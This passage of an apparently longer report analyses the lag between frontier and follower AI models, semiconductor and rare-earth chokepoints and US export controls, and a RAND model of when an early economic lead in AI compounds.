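Most estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and AISI. *How far behind are open models?* adds a comparison across 17 benchmarks. Eight of them are private, so developers cannot see the questions and train for them.

| Followers and test | Time behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
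| Open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, visual reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
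| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a good reason to distrust the shortest lags. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted 12 on which the model beat Claude Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Those results are impressive for a model that anyone can download, but a private test would be better evidence that Moonshot had nearly caught up.

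The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months (2023 to late 2025) to four (early 2026), while AISI's range for hacking fell from an earlier 6–10 months. Most recent estimates are between four and ten months. If capability doubles every two months, as Eth and Davidson roughly estimate for the mid-2020s, a lag of that length makes the leader 4 to 32 times as capable as its rivals. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stayed the same, the leader would be 16 to about 1,000 times as capable.

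Heavy spending does not guarantee a model close to the best. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gave Anthropic's model 65 points on its index. The same firm gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and the cheaper Muse Ember 36. (It revises the index from time to time, so the November scores are not comparable with those from June.) Muse Wonder is a wide 21 points behind, even though Meta is among the world's biggest buyers of AI chips, but Meta also has a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. The near-parity between Anthropic and OpenAI can't be assumed for the rest of the industry.

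Old AI capabilities become cheap very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices fell faster. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

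This estimate concerns the price of using models, not the cost of training them. A follower's hospitals and software firms can soon afford what only the leader's customers could buy a year earlier. The estimate doesn't show how soon the follower could train a rival to the leader's newest model. The leader also benefits from lower prices, because it can run more copies of its own systems for the same money.

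### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer think the companies can release these models safely. Employees who want a slowdown have some reason to stress the models' power, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

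The hidden advantage may have grown during 2026. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but by less than Mythos had improved on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. The sources in November described a much larger difference.

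Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. If a follower's public models trail by four months, and the leader waits three months before a release while the follower waits one, the follower is really six months behind. A developer that releases open-weight models almost as soon as they are ready would therefore be further behind than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models back, so the private gap between them could be as small as the public one. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are some evidence that it is.

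### What internal-only use would change

Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rivals could then neither download the weights nor distil the model from its outputs. They would also take longer to rediscover its abilities independently, because no product would show them what was within reach, and they might not know how far behind they were. Meanwhile, the leader could keep using the model to speed up its own research.

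If the leading developer used its system only internally, rivals could still catch up by hiring its staff or stealing the model's weights. Each employee who left would know more that outsiders did not, and the weights would be a more valuable target, although fewer machines would need to hold them. Internal-only use would also do little to keep the developer ahead of a rival that was making the same discoveries with its own hidden models.

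This secrecy would cost the leader revenue that helps to buy the chips on which its lead depends, while a competitor that kept selling its best model could use the income to catch up. Some people therefore favour letting companies keep the model to themselves but sell products built on it for business, science and mathematics. Rivals could still learn something from those products, but much less than from open access to the model. Governments could also limit the secrecy by requiring companies to release their models. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Axios a different reason for caution, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

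## Where AI development has chokepoints, and what strengthens or weakens them

A leader that cannot keep rivals from learning its methods may still be able to keep them from getting the machines those methods need. To do that, it needs a chokepoint. An input is a chokepoint only if AI developers need it, few suppliers make it, a follower cannot replace it soon, and whoever controls the suppliers can withhold it in practice. Electricity is not a chokepoint because, although AI developers need it, thousands of companies generate it.

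Whether a follower can replace a withheld input soon enough depends on the pace of AI development. A follower that needs four years to build its own chip industry can still compete if the transition to superintelligence takes a decade, but its chips will arrive too late if the transition takes one year. Withholding an input is also hard, because a government needs legal authority over the supplier, a way to catch smugglers, and enough resolve to accept its own companies' lost sales.

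Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how states come to control chokepoints. Banks gain most from joining the payment network that other banks already use, so traffic gathers at a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which the two political scientists call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, has been used in both ways. The US Treasury searched its records for terrorist finance after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

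A state can have authority over a foreign company that it doesn't own. The best lithography machines come from the Netherlands and the best chips from Taiwan, but their makers rely on American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover many goods made abroad with American technology or software. A Taiwanese chipmaker then has to choose between selling to a forbidden customer and keeping its American suppliers.

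### The AI supply chain

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. Foundries such as TSMC use these machines to make processors designed by Nvidia. Stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* sit next to the processor, where they hold data and deliver it fast enough to keep the processor busy. The processor and memory together form an AI accelerator, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these.

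The table applies the four conditions to each stage and to refined minerals. The replacement times for the chip stages are for China, because it is the follower trying hardest to build the whole chain at home. They come from a September 2026 Epoch AI study, which Somala and Bye (2026) summarise in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* The shares for TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies come from Stead and Hobbs.

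| Input | Main suppliers and share | Time to replace | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, all of them | Probably after 2030 | Yes, the strongest |
| Fabrication of the best chips | TSMC, about 90% | Chinese chips about half as dense until at least 2030 | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | Chinese supply short through 2028, better by 2030 | Yes, but stockpiles and smuggling delay the effect |
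| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 83% by value | Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030 | Partly, because followers can smuggle or rent them |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, over two-thirds of AI capacity | About two years per building | Against small companies, but not against large states |
| Electric power | Many in every large country | Years for a large power station | No, though local shortages cause delays |
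| Refined gallium and rare earths | China, nearly all gallium and about 90% of rare earths | Several years | Yes, if China withholds them for long enough |

Lithography is the strongest chokepoint because its machines are hard to hide or copy. An extreme ultraviolet machine is about the size of a bus, has over 100,000 parts and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. An AI accelerator, by contrast, fits in a suitcase, and a developer can use one on another continent without owning it.

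China's largest foundry, SMIC, relies on an older kind of lithography machine that has to print the finest layers in several passes. This is slower, costs more and makes faulty chips more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use.

### American chip controls and their effects

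The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. Stockpiling delayed the effect of the memory rule. Before it came into force, Chinese companies had stored more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Epoch AI expects this stock to last until 2026. Any follower that sees a restriction coming can stockpile to delay its effect.

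Huawei has also responded to the shortage by designing accelerators that use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which makes them better at processing prompts than at generating answers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, half of them with this slower memory. Another 430,000 will use memory from the stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 will use other smuggled memory. Only 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories.

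Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and Nvidia's are also much faster. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Nvidia's output comes to about 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4% as much.

Solving the memory problem would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia, because chip manufacturing is another chokepoint. If Huawei had only Chinese memory in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and would get 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, a combined gap of almost 200-fold. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to ninefold, because Nvidia keeps moving to denser chips that SMIC can't make. The combined gap would still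 be about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers gave it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

These figures depend on analysts' forecasts and on product plans that either company may fail to meet. Still, by Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would remain more than 20-fold behind through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory, even at the favourable end of the range.

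A government can weaken its own chokepoint by selling the technology it controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against loosening the export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, an improved H100. Selling China three million of these chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

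China's shortage of computing power shows in satellite images of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They arrived at about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s. That was about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest data centre. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Given the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate, the share could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

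China has plenty of energy, so energy isn't what limits Huawei's Horinger site, but the site is still growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 had in November 2026. China could in principle make up for small sites by having many of them, but Cottier and Bye searched its main data-centre hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

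Chinese developers have therefore looked for chips abroad. A data centre in Thailand could buy Nvidia's best accelerators and rent them out remotely to a company barred from buying them. In a social media post in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of using such chips in Thailand and of acquiring servers that contained them, probably to train its models. The post is thin evidence for the details. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

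In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to restrict the rental route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chips. According to the law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger.

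This chokepoint depends on surveillance (the "panopticon"), because a cloud company has to know who owns its customers before it can cut them off. A Chinese developer that rents through a front company may go undetected if the seller makes few checks. Perhaps for that reason, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt, which gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local competitors in all five countries.

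Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days in all, to get a licence, so the only evidence of the rule's effects so far is what people expect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. If each new model is four months behind the frontier when it is released, going from six to twelve months between releases would raise the average lag from seven months to ten, and the lag just before the next release from ten months to 16.

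A shortage of chips would not be the only cause of such a delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that, at the same time, American AI companies were cracking down on tactics their Chinese rivals had long relied on. If Moonshot's next model is late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the chip shortage and how much from lost opportunities to distil American models.

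Huawei's chips are the obvious alternative, and DeepSeek has had mixed results with them. When it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how immature Huawei's software is. Running a finished model is less demanding. In December 2026, according to the news site TechNode, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

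Training on Chinese chips may be catching up too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, software is a temporary obstacle, but the number and speed of the chips will continue to hold China back.

### China's mineral licences

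China has its own chokepoint in the refining of gallium and rare earths. Gallium goes into radio and power chips, and rare earths go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and precision machinery, including the machines that make chips. Neither is especially rare in the ground, but other countries lack refineries because refining is dirty and Chinese producers have undercut their competitors for decades.

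In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, both used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it extended licensing to seven rare earths and to magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at its Chicago plant for a week in May. Under much broader rules that China announced that October, foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and China would decide case by case on uses in advanced chips. The approach closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

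China did not carry out most of the October rules. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, it suspended them until November 10, 2026. The United States in turn suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China also paused its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States but kept the April licensing system. This exchange is good evidence that the mineral chokepoint works, since a threat to use it persuaded the United States to suspend one of its own export controls.

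China's leverage from rare earths also wears off slowly. China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by stockpiling and recycling them and by financing an Australian producer. More than a decade later, Japan still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Countries could build refineries faster in an emergency, when price would matter less, but probably not within the few months that a lead in AI might last.

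A mineral embargo would do little to a leader in those months either. Accelerators already running need no more gallium or magnets, and chipmakers use so little that they can store a year's supply. The embargo would hurt later, as factories ran out of spare parts and new machines.

### What strengthens chokepoints

The rising cost of frontier AI leaves fewer companies able to compete. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. To match Anthropic's current rate, a newcomer would have to raise $40 billion a year and persuade Nvidia or a cloud company to serve it ahead of established customers.

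Little of that money needs to go on the final training run of any one model. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in a single quarter. The rest pays for things such as experiments, larger models, and running Claude for customers and Anthropic's own staff.

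By the same arithmetic, the Horinger site could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or ten weeks if Huawei's software used the chips half as efficiently. American controls therefore don't prevent a Chinese company from training a model with that much computation, but they do limit how many experiments it can run beforehand to find a good training method and how many copies of the model it can run afterwards.

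A follower with an equally good model but a twenty-fifth of the chips can run only a twenty-fifth as many copies. That matters more as AI does more of the work, because each copy is in effect a worker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives this as the main reason for not judging the race by benchmarks. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that America's real advantage was owning far more chips, and more advanced ones. The forecast overestimated Chinese models, but the argument about total computing power has held up well.

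Economies of scale keep the number of suppliers small. A factory for the most advanced chips costs over $20 billion before it makes any, so the company with the most orders can charge the least per chip, and it also learns fastest how to avoid defects. Software has a similar effect. According to Epoch AI, frontier developers push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes for all its customers. A rival chip with equal hardware but fewer demanding users would improve more slowly.

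AI companies also rely on outside money, because they pay for chips and buildings long before they earn the money back from customers. This reliance helps newcomers when investors are generous, but in a crash it favors companies with other sources of income. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the AI boom with the American railway boom and warns that dominant firms could absorb failed rivals unless regulators act first. A bankrupt AI company's chips would still be useful, and Microsoft or Google could buy them cheaply. A bust could therefore slow AI development while concentrating it in fewer companies.

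### What weakens chokepoints

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level falls about sixfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had earlier estimated about threefold. Kaplan also credits rapid algorithmic progress for models that set new records with so few operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

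At either rate, a fixed limit on chips soon becomes ineffective. The November rule allows a data centre to provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, these would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which is too slow to be a threat. But after two years of sixfold annual improvement, reaching the same ability would take a thirty-sixth of the computation, and the same chips could finish in three and a half months. At the slower, threefold rate, they would need about 14 months.

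Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish wants governments to lower their training compute thresholds for this reason. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as saying that regulation starting at 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the advice more credible.

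The disclosure also worries people who hope to control AI by monitoring large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that some proposals would let developers publish their algorithms freely, on the assumption that only monitored sites would have enough chips to use them. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a frontier model, many unmonitored sites may soon be able to train one. Vladimir_Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the best ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have needed more.

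The leader's extra chips still help, because the leader can use the same algorithms. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that AI computing capacity worldwide grows about 3.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold annual gain from better algorithms, that growth multiplies what a typical developer can do in training by about 20 a year. As a rough estimate, a follower with equally good algorithms, equally fast growth and a twenty-fifth of the chips would be about 13 months behind (log 25 / log 20 = 1.07 years). A follower that started level but got no new chips would still gain sixfold a year from better algorithms, so it would fall behind by about five months for every year of the leader's progress.

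The lags that Epoch AI and others have measured for Chinese and open-weight models are mostly shorter than 13 months. This fits the evidence that their developers have had access to foreign chips and have been able to learn from American models, and it suggests the lag will grow if the United States cuts off both. The calculation also assumes that followers get every new algorithm immediately. A leader that kept its algorithms secret would benefit from better methods as well as extra chips.

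Developers can also spread training over many sites, as Google did in 2023 when it linked several data centres to train Gemini Ultra. Traffic between sites is the slowest part, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Developers who train this way don't need a single giant building and power supply, so data centres and local power become a weaker chokepoint and the project is harder to detect. They still need at least as many chips, so the chokepoints further up the supply chain remain.

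According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule addresses this by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole. Twenty separate sites with 700 H100s each might still escape the limit if nobody linked them. They would be poorly suited to one large training run, but their 14,000 chips would work well for running finished models or small experiments.

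Developing substitute chips is the slowest of these ways around the chokepoint, but the most complete. Huawei's best way to compensate for its weak chips is to connect more of them. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 accelerators at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard unit has 72. Chip counts alone make Huawei's systems look better than they are, because any two chips in Nvidia's unit can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's have to share crowded connections. That may not matter much for some popular model designs, which send many tiny messages between chips.

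Export controls help Huawei by giving it customers, which is the usual objection to them. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and Huawei learns what to fix from the problems they find. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and have begun to train some. The objection is weaker while Huawei can't meet the demand it already has. In September 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for China. For now, extra customers can do more to improve Huawei's software than to increase its output.

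### Dependence as a restraint on the leader

A chokepoint gives its holder power even if the holder does not lead in AI. The United States holds several chip chokepoints against China, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each hold one against the United States. If an American company or president tried to use AI to dominate the world, those three countries could in principle stop supplying chipmaking machines, processors and memory, respectively. To preserve this kind of check, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that each depends on the others.

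Companies can be just as dependent. The chips at Colossus 2 belong to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic among the users, so a leading AI developer runs part of its work on a competitor's machines. SpaceXAI could raise the price or refuse to renew the contract. It also learns roughly how much computing power Anthropic uses there, and when.

How quickly an outsider can restrain a leader depends on whether the outsider controls chips the leader already uses or only the supply of new ones. If TSMC stopped making chips for a leader, the chips the leader already owned would keep working, but its share of the world's computing power would halve in about seven months if everyone else kept growing at the present rate. That would seriously hurt the leader in a contest lasting years, but it would do little against an intelligence explosion on existing chips, which could be over before the shortage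 was felt. A cloud company can switch off rented chips in an afternoon. Investors would act more slowly than a cloud company but faster than a chipmaker, because a developer that spends $10 billion a quarter can't go long without new money unless its customers cover its costs.

The outsider also has to be willing to act. Taiwan relies on American protection, and the Netherlands and South Korea are American allies, so none of them would lightly cut off the United States. They would first have to recognise what the leader was doing, which is difficult if it keeps its best systems for internal use. China has less to lose from a confrontation, but withholding its minerals would take effect too slowly to stop a fast-moving project.

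A leader that foresees such restraints can reduce them by owning its chips instead of renting them, stockpiling memory and spare parts, and paying for factories at home. Google, which has gone further than most, designs its own accelerators, runs its own data centres and funds much of its AI from advertising profits. Nvidia, cloud companies and nervous investors therefore could not easily stop it, though it still depends on TSMC to make its chips.

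## When an early economic lead compounds and when it fades

A leader can spend its income from AI on more chips, use the chips to run more AI, and earn more income. If this loop is strong enough, a small economic lead keeps growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the think tank RAND, works out how strong the loop has to be. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which feedback within the economy keeps widening the leader's advantage in productivity and income, until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter.

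The definition of a decisive economic advantage depends on whether the leader's lead is growing or shrinking, not on its size. A leader twice as rich as the follower may have a decisive economic advantage if its lead is growing, while one ten times as rich has only a first-mover advantage if its lead is shrinking.

### How past leads eroded

Large technological leads have usually eroded. Britain tried to protect its lead in textile machinery by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. By 1913 the United States and Germany each manufactured more than Britain. American engineers invented the integrated circuit, but in the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips,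 and the best processors now come from Taiwan. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma attributes the loss of both leads to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns.

Followers can catch up because copying is usually cheaper than inventing. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting existing technology.

But a lead can take a long time to fade. Britain remained the leading industrial power for most of the nineteenth century and in that time expanded what became the largest empire in history. The old cases also can't show what happens when a technology helps to improve itself, since spinning machines played no part in designing their successors.

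### Three gaps and how they change

Sytsma's model tracks three gaps between a leading economy and a follower. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more the leader's technology produces from each unit of labour, human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labour the leader has once AI workers are included. If AI adds the equivalent of nine workers per person in the leading country and four in the follower, the leader has ten units of labour per person and the follower has five, a twofold gap. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

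Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so 0 means equality, 0.7 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. The gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)
- Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the amount, if any, by which Δz exceeds Δh)
- Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Term | What it measures | Range Sytsma tried |
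|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds capacity | −0.37 to −0.10 |
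| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much of an income advantage goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The λ terms are easiest to understand as half-lives or doubling times. If nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves about every five years when λx is −0.14 and doubles about every five years when λx is +0.14. Because the gap is a logarithm, each doubling squares the underlying ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold.

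The last equation also contains Δy, the gap in income per person, which depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and machines. If investors respond quickly and hardware is plentiful, Δy equals Δx + Δz. A leader with technology twice as good and 1.5 times as much labour then earns three times as much per person as the follower. If capital builds up slowly, the same leader at first earns only about 2.2 times as much.

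The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it reliably does what its operators want. Sytsma relaxes the first assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, although its timing could change.

### Compounding without an intelligence explosion

Suppose λx is negative, so the follower is copying technology faster than the leader's technology improves itself. The lead can still compound. Wider use of AI gives the leader data and experience, these improve its technology, and better technology makes still wider use worthwhile. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. When hardware is plentiful, it overcomes the follower's catching up if

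βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of the flywheel. The right side is the combined strength of the two forces that close the gaps, and it is positive because both λ terms are negative.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI just because its AI has improved, so ρ drops out of the condition. Growth then depends on the slower loop through income and hardware, in which extra income pays for chips, the chips allow more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. The lead compounds if

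βμ > λx(λh + μ).

In a case that Sytsma calls the "stable gap", whether an early lead grows depends on how much hardware is available. All three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow because βρ (0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225). With scarce hardware, it doesn't grow because βμ (0.010) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015).

A technology gap of 1, which is a 2.7-fold lead, illustrates the reason. The follower's copying reduces this gap by 0.15 each year. To offset this, the leader needs a deployment gap of 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.2 is 0.15. With plentiful hardware, the leader's better technology supports a deployment gap of 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7, far more than it needs. With scarce hardware, its extra income supports a hardware gap of only 0.5, which is too small.

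In the second case, the lead takes about 30 years to halve according to the equations, so the follower would spend a generation behind even though it was catching up.

If every other value stayed the same, a modest increase in investment would also make the lead start to compound, once μ passed about 0.064. Sytsma scales μ so that its range corresponds roughly to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, which puts the threshold at 6% to 7% of GDP. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about 0.4% of world GDP. The figure for the United States alone would be higher, but still well below the threshold in this example.

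Stronger learning from use would lower that threshold. In another of Sytsma's cases, where β and ρ are both 0.9, the lead compounds whether hardware is plentiful or scarce, even though the AI is no more productive than a human worker and the follower copies quickly.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI that can do all human work. Sytsma therefore ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges in the table. The runs covered eight set-ups, each combining a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with fast or slow capital investment.

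The two economies converged in about 20% of runs, whatever the set-up. The head start mattered much more for how large a growing lead became. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. An economy that starts out equal to another would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead in 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but smaller, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

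A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs, and 1,942 of them (96%) had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing technology. Of the other 82, the loop through income and hardware produced 80 and the development flywheel produced two. The flywheel rarely produces a gap that large on its own because leaders in the model run short of hardware as they deploy more AI. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

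These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in 62.5% of draws. When λx is positive, the lead always grows because nothing in the technology equation can shrink it, so well over half of the runs were bound to diverge. More than half of the runs with a negative λx converged.

About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λx, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the 1,500 or so runs with a negative λx. For someone who gives self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) a 20% chance and accepts the rest of the model, the chance of a hundredfold gap would therefore be about 20%, compared with 51% across all the simulations.

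The upper limit for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts with software that doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year, and assumes that automated research quadruples the pace of progress. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals copy what they can. Multiplying the extra growth by these fractions (3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25) gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The share that rivals fail to copy is a guess, and it affects the result as much as the speed-up does.

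The calculation also gives the amount by which the gap widens each year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the gap to get that amount. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the gap grows faster in the model than the calculation supports. The model also keeps λx constant for 20 years, though an intelligence explosion could run out of improvements much sooner. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

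### Acting after the gap has opened

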